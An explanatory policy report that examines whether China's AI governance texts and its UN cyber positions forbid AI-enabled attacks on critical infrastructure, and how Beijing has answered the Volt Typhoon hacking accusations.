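# China's official position on AI red lines and attacks on critical infrastructure

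## What do China's AI governance documents say about limits on AI?

Since 2023, China's government has called for AI to stay under human control. At the United Nations, it supports the rule that no state should damage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. The United States and its allies accuse China of breaking into such infrastructure, which China denies. Whether China's two positions amount to a ban on using AI to attack a power grid depends on what the documents contain and on a few terms that diplomats, security agencies and scientists sometimes use differently.

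In the international debate on AI, a red line is a prohibition agreed between states on a use or behaviour of AI that they consider unacceptable in all circumstances. The term doesn't cover promises to be careful or limits that one country sets for its own companies. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, transport, finance, health and communications. An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a human directs it. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later, without disrupting it now. Attribution is the public finding that a named state or group carried out a cyber operation.

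红线 (literally "red line") is a limit that nobody may cross, while 底线 ("bottom line") is a minimum that must hold. Officials often use 底线 loosely for any basic requirement.

### Which statements represent the Chinese state

China's AI governance documents are not treaties, so they do not bind China under international law. They differ in how far other governments can treat them as official state positions. Initiatives and speeches by Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, carry the most authority, but outsiders rarely see their full text. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's most substantive remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo study sessions, and the public saw only summaries of those.

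Foreign ministry papers and submissions to UN bodies set out the position that Chinese diplomats defend, and the ministry's spokespersons apply it to current events. Ministries and regulators also issue their own plans and guidelines, some of which later become rules for companies in China. A signed article by a minister shows the ministry's thinking but does not create a rule.

Opinion in state media carries less weight than official statements. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) opens with questions closely modelled on those in a speech Xi had given the month before. Such commentary is useful as a reflection of policy, but no foreign government could hold China to a phrase that appears only there. Scientists' letters do not represent the state. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined foreign colleagues in a statement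 on AI-driven attacks and critical infrastructure at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). IDAIS is a series of unofficial meetings, and the scientists committed only themselves.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation in Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China still stood by it in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development as its contribution on AI (China, 2025).

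In the English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the phrase on human control appears in the clause about testing, one of eleven. In that clause, China proposes assessing and managing AI in tiers according to risk. It also asks "R&D entities" (AI developers) to make their systems more explainable, to ensure "that AI always remains under human control", and to keep the technology open to review, monitoring and tracing. This duty falls on developers and concerns how AI behaves. A state agency that ordered an AI system to break into a foreign power company, and kept the system under human control throughout, would not obviously breach it.

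The clause on sovereignty comes closer to addressing the conduct of states. Under it, those who supply AI products and services abroad should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. The Chinese text, but not the English version, adds that suppliers should accept those countries' jurisdiction. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs or jeopardise their sovereignty. The examples in that sentence all concern information and political interference, so a lawyer could argue only by inference that it also covers blacking out a foreign city as a threat to that country's sovereignty.

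China calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. It sets a softer standard for governments: all countries, "especially major countries", should adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, which leaves each government to decide what is prudent. In the same clause, China also asks countries to respect the relevant international laws, which would include any existing legal limit on attacking infrastructure.

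The Initiative's firmest language is about access to technology. It says all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It uses the verb "oppose" four times, against the manipulation and interference described above, ideological blocs that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, and the theft, tampering or leaking of personal information. The last of these is the closest the Initiative comes to addressing hacking. China also supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it wants states to reach decisions gradually and by consensus.

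The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) does not use the terms 红线 ("red line") or 底线 ("bottom line"). It also does not mention cyberattacks or critical infrastructure. Only its sentence on military AI is relevant to a state using AI for attack.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is longer and more practical than the Initiative, but contains less about limits on AI. It was published on 26 July 2025 by the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which is also a high-level government meeting. The first nine of its 13 points deal mainly with development: innovation, industry, digital infrastructure, open-source communities, data, energy, standards and public sector use. Point 10 is the first to focus on safety.

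That point goes beyond the Initiative in places. China proposes that countries share information about AI threats and prepare emergency responses, that developers follow secure development standards and protect data during training, and that AI services be traceable to prevent misuse. In point 11, China backs two UN bodies then being set up, an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Point 12, on helping developing countries, includes a proposal for platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Mutual recognition could matter in practice because it requires governments to agree on what a safety test should measure.

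The rest of the safety material is general. The plan sets no capability threshold or deadline, forbids no use, and names no inspector. Its passage on misuse no longer mentions terrorists and criminals, whom the Initiative singles out. The plan also omits the Initiative's sentence on military AI and its requirement that AI always remain under human control, keeping only the words "controllability" and "controllable" from that requirement.

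The Chinese text, carried by the news site Huanqiu as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), again contains neither 红线 ("red line") nor 底线 ("bottom line"), and it doesn't mention cyberattacks or attacks by states. It repeatedly mentions infrastructure, including clean power, next-generation networks and data centres, but always as something to build or share.

### Red lines inside China

The vocabulary missing from these diplomatic texts appears in domestic policy. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, senior officials responsible for cyberspace and law called for precise legal "red lines and high lines" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (China Daily, 2025). In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, software that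 carries out tasks with some independence (Yang, 2026). The guidelines make safety a bottom-line requirement and provide for clear bottom lines and red lines in the use of agents. The Chinese authorities set these red lines for companies and users at home and can change them at will, and no other country is party to them.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the domestic document closest to foreign debates on AI safety. It was released on 15 September 2025, during China's cybersecurity awareness week (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration issued it: the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. The framework lists nearly thirty risks and technical countermeasures for them (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What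 to do About Them*). The drafters worry that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could train "malicious models" from open-source ones. The framework is more concrete about loss of control than Xi's Initiative. It says that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

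Even so, the framework is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience is domestic and that it lays no groundwork for any specific international agreement. It may still have effects, because China turns such guidance into standards quickly. The committee had a draft plan of standards ready four months after the first version of the framework. But those standards would govern Chinese developers. A technical framework of this sort cannot prohibit one state from attacking another, whatever its wording on cyberattacks or limits on AI.

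### Shanghai, July 2026

Xi brought human control back into China's diplomatic texts with his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She cautions that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech shows that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about AI systems with aims of their own.

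In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees somewhat more significance in it. She observes that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks on AI, while Xi gave it a prominent place. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

The official English text of Xi's speech sets no red line and does not mention cyberattacks or critical infrastructure. Xi asked governments to prevent "abuses and malicious use" without saying whose. In the same passage, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is a complaint about American restrictions.

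The government issued its new action plan at the same conference. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) attributes the plan to the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, and the plan reflects a planning agency's priorities. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, one of which is collaboration on AI safety governance. The others are data supply, access to computing power, open-source sharing, AI in industry, training of talent, rules and standards, and "AI for Good". The summary in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) covers open-source communities, data and help for developing countries, but does not mention red lines or attacks.

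Two narrower texts also came out that day. One was an action plan on AI ethics developed under the guidance of the industry ministry (CADE, *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, 2026). The other was the Cyberspace Administration's proposal for common standards and safety measures for AI agents (CADE, *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, 2026).

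China's AI documents may not mention attacks because China addresses cyber operations between states in separate UN papers. The following week, its delegation submitted one of these papers to the Global Mechanism, the new permanent UN body on cyber security between states, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). The omission therefore does not by itself show that China wants AI attacks to be permissible, but it does mean that nobody can cite the AI documents as a Chinese commitment against such attacks.

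### Chen Yixin's essay and the question of slowing down

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, finally wrote about AI, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure together in an essay published in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September 2026. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, which Western governments accuse of hacking abroad.

Chen lists six risks, which the finance site JRJ reproduced at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The first is to political security. He says hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply in a country where more than 500 million people use AI products. The second is cyberattack, and the third is espionage and data leaks, including by Chinese users who enter sensitive material into foreign AI products. The fourth is technological monopoly by countries that restrict exports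 in the name of national security. The fifth is the strain that opaque algorithms and outdated law put on social governance. The sixth is the changing character of war, for which his example is the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen is most specific about cyberattacks. He writes that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI is used against AI. He says some countries and organisations can already find flaws in bulk and automatically link them into a path of attack. He considers this a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, and in this passage he discusses China only as a possible victim. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his remedies, which are defensive and domestic: security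 reviews, a supervision platform with early warning, research on chips and software, and faster legislation. He proposes no rule against states, including China, using such models to attack.

Chen does use the term 底线. JRJ quotes him as writing that China must see the opportunities, recognise the risks and "hold the bottom line" (守牢底线). In context, this means a minimum of security for China as it develops AI. The English account in China Daily omits the term and refers instead to ensuring that security "is maintained". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates Chen as describing Xi's policy in similar terms, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

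Those priorities leave little room for slowing AI development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed such calls even as it published the warning. *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the essay itself does not respond to them. The calls came from American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just urged a slower pace and closer coordination among AI companies, the US government and other democracies, a group that excludes China. The minister, who lists American technology controls among the six dangers of AI, would probably see a slowdown on those terms as much like another control. Meanwhile, Xi was proposing an open-source AI community to the BRICS countries.

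Washington was no keener on a coordinated slowdown. When asked about one, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). The same article reports that the hacking ability of the newest models has caused a real shift in Beijing. A small team in California had recently said it used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both powers were coming to a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks. He added that China worries that others will use "security" as a tool to restrict its technological development.

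## What rule on attacks against infrastructure does China support at the United Nations?

China supports a voluntary UN rule against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Diplomats call it norm 13(f) because it appears in paragraph 13 of a 2015 UN report. It is one of 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, none of which mentions AI. UN texts use "ICTs" (information and communications technologies) where most people would say "cyber".

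### How the 11 norms came about

UN member states began discussing cyber security in the late 1990s, at first through small groups of governmental experts. Kastelic (2026) traces the talks in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2010, one group reported that states had no shared understanding of the norms for their use of information and communications technologies. The next group agreed in 2013 that international law applies to that use, and the group after it wrote the 11 norms between July 2014 and June 2015.

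Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, wrote the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). They adopted it by consensus, so China's expert, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, accepted all 11 of its norms. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had also proposed an international code of conduct for information security, which the experts only noted.

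The General Assembly then passed a resolution, without a vote, calling on every member state to be guided by the report. Cuba and Iran later objected that such a small group could not speak for everyone. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) gave all member states a seat. Its second mandate ran from 2021 to 2025 and ended with the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), in which all states reaffirmed the earlier reports and their norms. The OEWG's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first plenary meeting in New York in July 2026.

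China still endorses the norms. Its disarmament ambassador told a General Assembly committee that the UN framework containing them is the "cornerstone of rules and order in cyberspace" (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*).

### Norm 13(f), clause by clause

The norm applies to states, which should not "conduct or knowingly support" the forbidden activity. A state that hires hackers or equips a criminal gang to carry it out therefore also violates the norm. Governments that merely tolerate hackers on their soil are covered by a different norm, 13(c), under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

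The norm covers activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use and operation "to provide services to the public". In both cases, the activity must affect the infrastructure or the service. An attack that locks a hospital's computers without breaking them would be covered. The method makes no difference, so an attack run by an AI system counts as much as one carried out by a person.

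The rule is less clear about intent. "Intentionally" stands next to "damages", and a lawyer could argue over whether it also applies to "impairs". The question matters more with AI. If a state sends an AI agent to copy files from a power company and the agent crashes the control system, the state can plausibly deny that it intended any damage. That denial would be a weaker defense if "impairs" requires no intent.

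The norm's most important limit is that it covers only activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". The experts left those words out of their report's summary, which makes the rule look broader than it is. They also wrote that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. In a war, for example, a cyberattack on a power station that supplies an army might be lawful, and 13(f) would then not forbid it.

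Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. In guidance from 2021, another group of UN experts listed health care, energy, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples, and added that leaving a sector off the list does not mean condoning attacks on it. They also encouraged governments to review and oversee their own cyber activities that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure. This is the closest the guidance on 13(f) comes to addressing preparations for an attack, and it covers only internal supervision.

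The norm is voluntary. It uses the word "should" and provides for no inspections or penalties. The experts thought norms could still set expectations by which states judge one another's conduct. That only works if states can agree on who did what, and China and Western governments disagree on this.

### What China has asked for in the OEWG

China set out its position during the second OEWG most fully in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), which it submitted to the group that December. The position starts from sovereignty. China holds that each state has jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure, data and online activity in its territory, and the right to protect its systems against "threats, interference, attack and sabotage". It regards sovereignty in cyberspace as a "legally binding principle", according to *National position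 of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. This principle also supports a government's control over what its citizens do online, which serves China's domestic interests.

China asked states to "stand against" ICT activities that impair other states' critical infrastructure, or that impair or steal that infrastructure's important data. Unlike 13(f), this sentence has no qualifier about international law and does not mention intent. But a duty to "stand against" an activity is vaguer than a duty not to engage in it.

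China also wants new rules, including binding ones. In the same paper, it called for new international legal instruments designed for ICTs and suggested cyberterrorism as a subject. At the OEWG's fourth session, it proposed that all countries commit to "non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology". Several of its other proposals concerned data, supply chains and hidden backdoors in products. Kastelic lists these among the proposals that failed to win consensus.

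It is uncertain how far China would go towards a treaty. It did not join the six co-sponsors of Russia's draft UN convention on information security. But when the OEWG finished, China joined Russia, Iran and eight other states in a statement that Kastelic takes to mean they expected talks on a new legal regime. Shen took a milder position, asking the Global Mechanism to give equal weight to carrying out existing commitments and developing new ones. He also insisted on consensus without exception, which in practice lets any state, including China or the United States, block a rule.

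China resists applying the law of war to cyberspace in any detail. It wrote in 2021 that states should handle that law "with prudence" and avoid turning cyberspace into "a new battlefield". At the OEWG's first session, its delegation blamed some countries and military blocs for developing sophisticated cyber weapons (Wu (2021), in *Statement by Counsellor Wu Jianjian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). China worries that rules for fighting in cyberspace would make such fighting look normal. In the OEWG's final report, states recalled a 2021 response to this concern, which was that reciting the legal limits on warfare "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

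This reluctance makes the scope of 13(f) less clear, because the norm forbids only what international law already forbids. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project on cyber diplomacy, finds that China accepts the UN Charter's principles online but maintains that it remains unclear exactly how the laws on self-defence, state responsibility and armed conflict apply.

Attribution is the other obstacle. China was one of several OEWG delegations to stress how easily attackers can hide their identity, and in the tenth session it supported an impartial international body to decide who was responsible. Shen complained in 2025 that "disinformation about cyber attack attribution grows rampant" and asked for new rules on attribution, called 溯源取证 (tracing the source and collecting evidence) in the Chinese text of his speech. China can cite the 2015 report, in which the experts agreed that accusations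 of wrongful acts "should be substantiated" and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government.

The United States, Germany, France and Switzerland were among the countries that stressed that each state may decide for itself who carried out an attack. The case for an international body is that outsiders often cannot check an accusation based on secret intelligence, and the accuser may have political motives. But such a body would need the cooperation of the states it investigated, and if governments had to wait for its verdict, a careful attacker might never be named. The OEWG's final report does not record the dispute.

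### The Western reply

Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States opposed a new cyber treaty, arguing that the real problem was states' failure to follow existing rules. Japan warned that "premature" talks on a binding instrument might roll back what states had already agreed about existing law, EU Cyber Direct reports. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced technology. By the OEWG's first progress report, in 2022, all sides had formally accepted that states could develop new norms while carrying out old ones, but Kastelic finds that most still held firmly to their positions.

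The Western reply is strong for attacks that do obvious harm, because no new treaty is needed to establish that blacking out a foreign city in peacetime is wrong. It is weaker on hidden access, because better enforcement doesn't help if states disagree about whether such access is forbidden. Most of China's proposals concern other things, so they don't settle that disagreement either.

States agreed in the final report that AI models have lowered the barriers to malicious cyber activity, for instance by generating malware. In the seventh session, South Africa had proposed a new norm against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems, but it failed like the other proposals. Kastelic lists no similar proposal from China.

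### The 2020 initiative on stolen data

The words about stealing data come from an earlier Chinese text, the Global Initiative on Data Security, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched on 8 September 2020. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2022) explains that many observers took it as a response to the Trump administration's Clean Network programme, which sought to keep Chinese technology out of global internet infrastructure.

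The two accounts of its infrastructure clause differ. In the English text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), states should oppose activities that "impair or steal important data of other States' critical infrastructure". Read strictly, that protects only the data. In Wang Yi's summary, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) gives in Chinese and English, states should oppose using information technology to damage (破坏, which can also mean "sabotage") other countries' critical infrastructure or steal important data. The 2021 paper resolved the difference by naming both the infrastructure and its data.

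Norm 13(f) does not mention espionage, but China's clause on theft asks states to oppose one form of it. The initiative does not define "important data."

### China brings AI into the UN cyber talks

In May 2026, Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, connected AI to this debate at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva. He argued that frontier models have "significantly escalated global cyber threats" (Wang (2026), in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*). His example was an American company's new model, which he described as exceptionally skilled at both attack and defence. He did not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He objected that only a few companies and institutions had tested the model's cyber abilities, which in his view replaced national rules with corporate ones.

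Wang was also concerned about attacks by states. He said "a certain country" had openly claimed to have used cyber capabilities to damage others' critical infrastructure during a regional conflict, and cited media reports that such operations had already used frontier models. He argued that AI leaves less time to respond to an attack and that, because attackers are hard to identify, governments could more easily misjudge one another and drift into armed conflict.

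He asked for AI's effect on cyber security to go on the agenda of the Global Mechanism's thematic group on specific ICT security challenges, and for states to "jointly formulate international rules on AI and cybersecurity". He also wanted the major powers to lead, and offered cyber talks with the United States for that purpose. He committed China to negotiating rules but did not say what they should forbid, and there is no draft text yet.

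Part of a text came in July, in the paper China submitted to the Global Mechanism. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) contains the plainest sentence China has offered on the subject: "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". China applies this particularly to information infrastructure that affects people's wellbeing and public interests, in seven areas:

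- energy
- transportation
- water conservancy
- finance
- public services
- e-government
- defence science, technology and industry

The list is illustrative, since the words "in such areas as" come before it. It closely follows China's domestic list, as reproduced in *Political Declaration Between EU Member States, the United States of America*, a model agreement from the German think tank DGAP. The domestic list also includes public telecommunications and information services, which the 2026 paper does not name. The defence industry is the surprising entry, because norm 13(f) protects services to the public, which a missile factory does not provide. China's wording would put arms makers in the same category as waterworks, although arms makers are among the first things an enemy would want to disable in a war.

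The sentence is also stricter than the norm because it uses "shall" and has no exception for acts that international law permits. Taken literally, it would forbid cyber sabotage even between countries at war. China has not said whether it intends this, and position papers are not binding.

The sentence does not mention AI, though "cyber means" is broad enough to include it. Elsewhere in the paper, China warns that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks between countries, calls for global standards for testing the risks of large models, and says it wants AI to be a "new shield for cybersecurity". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin Jian did not mention sabotage and presented "digital sovereignty" as the new principle, meaning each country's right to choose its own AI technology without having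 to take sides.

### Three test cases

How much these texts forbid is easiest to see with a power company as the target and a foreign state behind the operation.

| Case | Norm 13(f) | China, 2020–2021 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-run attack cuts the power | Covered if contrary to international law | Covered | Covered |
| AI-assisted spying on the company | Not covered | Covered if it takes "important data" | Not covered |
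| Hidden access to the grid, never used | Probably not covered | Covered only if the intruder also steals or damages important data | Probably not covered |

A deliberate blackout is clearly covered, because it damages or impairs a public service and anyone would call it sabotage. Only the English text of the 2020 initiative leaves some doubt, because it focuses on data, and the 2021 paper removes that doubt. It remains unclear whether accidents are covered. "Sabotage" implies a purpose, so a state whose AI agent caused a blackout by mistake could argue that it had not committed sabotage.

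On spying, by contrast, China's older wording is stricter. If an AI system finds a flaw in the company's network, gets in and copies its substation plans without interrupting the power supply, neither 13(f) nor the 2026 sentence applies. The 2020 initiative does apply if the plans count as "important data", as they surely should. China did not repeat the clause on theft in its 2026 paper, but it did not withdraw it either.

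Hidden access is the hardest case and the one that matters most for pre-positioning. An intruder who spends three years in a grid's control system without operating any of it has damaged nothing and impaired no service, and preparing for sabotage is not the same as sabotage. The 2020 wording helps only indirectly. Intruders usually copy passwords and network maps on the way in, and a state could use the clause to object to that theft, but not to the access itself.

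China's views on sovereignty might go further. If sovereignty is binding and includes a right to protect systems against "threats", breaking into another country's grid looks like a violation even if nothing is switched off. Some Chinese scholars go further than this when China is the target. *Toward a fair and secure global cyberspace* (Xiao and Cao, 2025), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, treats alleged American implants in China's national time service as an unlawful use of force. But it also asks the international community to define attacks on critical infrastructure explicitly as unlawful, which suggests that Xiao and Cao don't think the present rules are clear enough.

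Some Western analysts want to close the gap. Elizabeth Vish of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wants Washington to declare that presence in civilian utilities is unacceptable whatever the intent (Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*). Her concern is Volt Typhoon, the hackers whom the United States links to the Chinese military. Her "redline" would be an American warning, not an agreement between states. She argues that such systems have no espionage value, so access to them is useful only for causing harm. That is probably too strong, since a foreign intelligence service might well want to know which lines supply a naval base. Still, under her redline Washington would not have to prove what an intruder was planning.

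Valentin Weber drafted the DGAP model agreement in 2023 as a fictional declaration by China, the United States and EU members. It repeats 13(f) and adds separate bans on planting dormant malware in electrical grids, nuclear command systems and early warning satellites in peacetime, and on spying on these systems. The added bans would be largely unnecessary if 13(f) already covered such acts.

Kastelic's list, which is not exhaustive, includes no proposal this explicit from any government in the OEWG. The closest wording is in Russian amendments from 2022, under which states should not exploit their advantages to undermine the "security and integrity" of other states' critical infrastructure. Secretly holding access to a foreign grid would arguably undermine its security and integrity, but the proposal never won consensus.

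## How does China answer accusations that it has hacked other countries' infrastructure?

China denies the accusations. Its officials usually reply that China opposes all hacking, that the evidence is political and that the United States is the real attacker. In the best-known case, Volt Typhoon, they also blame a criminal gang. Spokespersons rarely discuss technical details. On Volt Typhoon they rely on China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), which published three reports on the case in 2024.

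### The Volt Typhoon accusation

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group it first described in May 2023. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a warning about the group the same day. American agencies and their partners made a fuller accusation in February 2024 in a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

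The American agencies had confirmed break-ins at organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves. They believed the hackers wanted to be able to move from office networks into the systems that control physical equipment, and to disrupt that equipment in a major crisis or war with the United States. The agencies inferred this from the hackers' targets and behaviour. Once inside, the hackers did little except explore and come back for fresh passwords, sometimes over several years. Spies looking for documents would normally take them. In one case the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved on to another.

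The agencies did not accuse China of switching anything off. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Chinese intrusions into American energy systems have not caused outages. Volt Typhoon is therefore a case of hidden access, which norm 13(f) probably does not cover.

### Opposition to hacking and the charge of politics

China usually begins its replies with a stock statement that it opposes hacking in general. In October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "firmly opposes and combats hacking activities in accordance with law", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026). This does not settle whether a particular Chinese agency or contractor broke into a given network, and a government could say it sincerely while regarding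 its own intelligence work as lawful.

Spokespersons then call the accusation politically motivated disinformation. Mao also alleged a financial motive for the Volt Typhoon accusation, saying that American intelligence agencies and security companies had worked together to frame China to get bigger budgets and more government contracts (China's Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths* (2024)). The agencies do have an interest in making the threat look large, and they keep much of their intelligence secret. But they could still be right, so the argument is persuasive only if the technical case against China is weak, which CVERC tried to show.

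### CVERC's three reports

CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), published on 15 April with a national laboratory and the Chinese security company 360, is the most technical of the three. The investigators searched VirusTotal, Google's public scanning service, for 29 file samples that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had listed in May 2023. They found 13, which VirusTotal linked to five internet addresses. All five addresses also had links to Dark Power, a ransomware gang. CVERC found them in an April 2023 document about the gang by the security company ThreatMon, underneath a picture on the back cover. It concluded that Volt Typhoon was "more likely a cybercrime group".

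That evidence is thin. In CVERC's table, one of the addresses is connected with all 13 samples. The address could belong to the attackers, but it could also be an ordinary server that many programs contact when a scanner runs them, and CVERC did not rule this out. CVERC's analysis also omitted the February 2024 advisory, which was by then two months old, so it did not address the evidence from inside the victims' networks. A ransomware gang would have little reason to stay hidden in a water company's network for years.

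CVERC cited the timing of US announcements as evidence that the agencies wanted larger budgets. On 31 January 2024, days before the president's budget request was due, the heads of four US cyber and security agencies told a congressional committee about the Chinese threat. The same day, the Justice Department announced an operation against the hackers' network of hijacked routers. In March, the White House asked for $3 billion for CISA, $103 million more than the year before. The dates and sums are verifiable, but they show only that the agencies stood to gain.

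In July, CVERC went further and called Volt Typhoon a disinformation campaign by US intelligence. According to China Daily's summary, CVERC alleged that officials had invented a Chinese hacking group and used it to win money and the renewal of Section 702, the law under which American agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies. CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster, reports that CVERC considered Section 702 a legal foundation of America's "hacker empire". CVERC's new evidence was that ThreatMon had removed the five addresses from its document. Citing an anonymous source at the company, CVERC claimed that intelligence agencies were responsible for the removal.

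The companies rejected this within days. In The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied any American pressure and said ThreatMon had removed the clues because further analysis suggested they might be wrong. He said that unrelated groups can share such clues and that drawing firm conclusions from them is misleading. CVERC had also cited the American company Trellix, whose head of threat intelligence, John Fokker, said CVERC had used his company's blog "to support a false conclusion".

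*Beijing accused of misusing Western research*, another article in The Record, describes how CVERC misread a third company, Mandiant. Mandiant had written that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon successfully break into a certain brand of network device. CVERC took this to contradict CISA's warning that the group exploited such devices, but Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself.

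CVERC answered its critics in October in *Volt Typhoon III* (2024). It argued that investigators often cite other companies' research and reach different conclusions. It also asked why ThreatMon had deleted a whole page, including server addresses and ransom wallets, if only some of the clues were wrong. That is a fair question for ThreatMon, but even the original page would show only that the same addresses appear in two investigations. CVERC also said that more than 50 foreign experts had contacted it with doubts about the American case, but it named none of them (The Hacker News, 2024).

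Most of the 59 pages concern American spying. CVERC described Marble, an American toolkit from 2015 or earlier that disguises code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. CVERC inferred that Volt Typhoon was a "False Flag operation". Marble is evidence that American agencies prepared to mislead investigators, but not that they did so in this case. It also fits the case poorly because, according to the February advisory, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware once inside a network. The group relies on stolen accounts and the victim's own tools, which leaves little code where Chinese text could be inserted.

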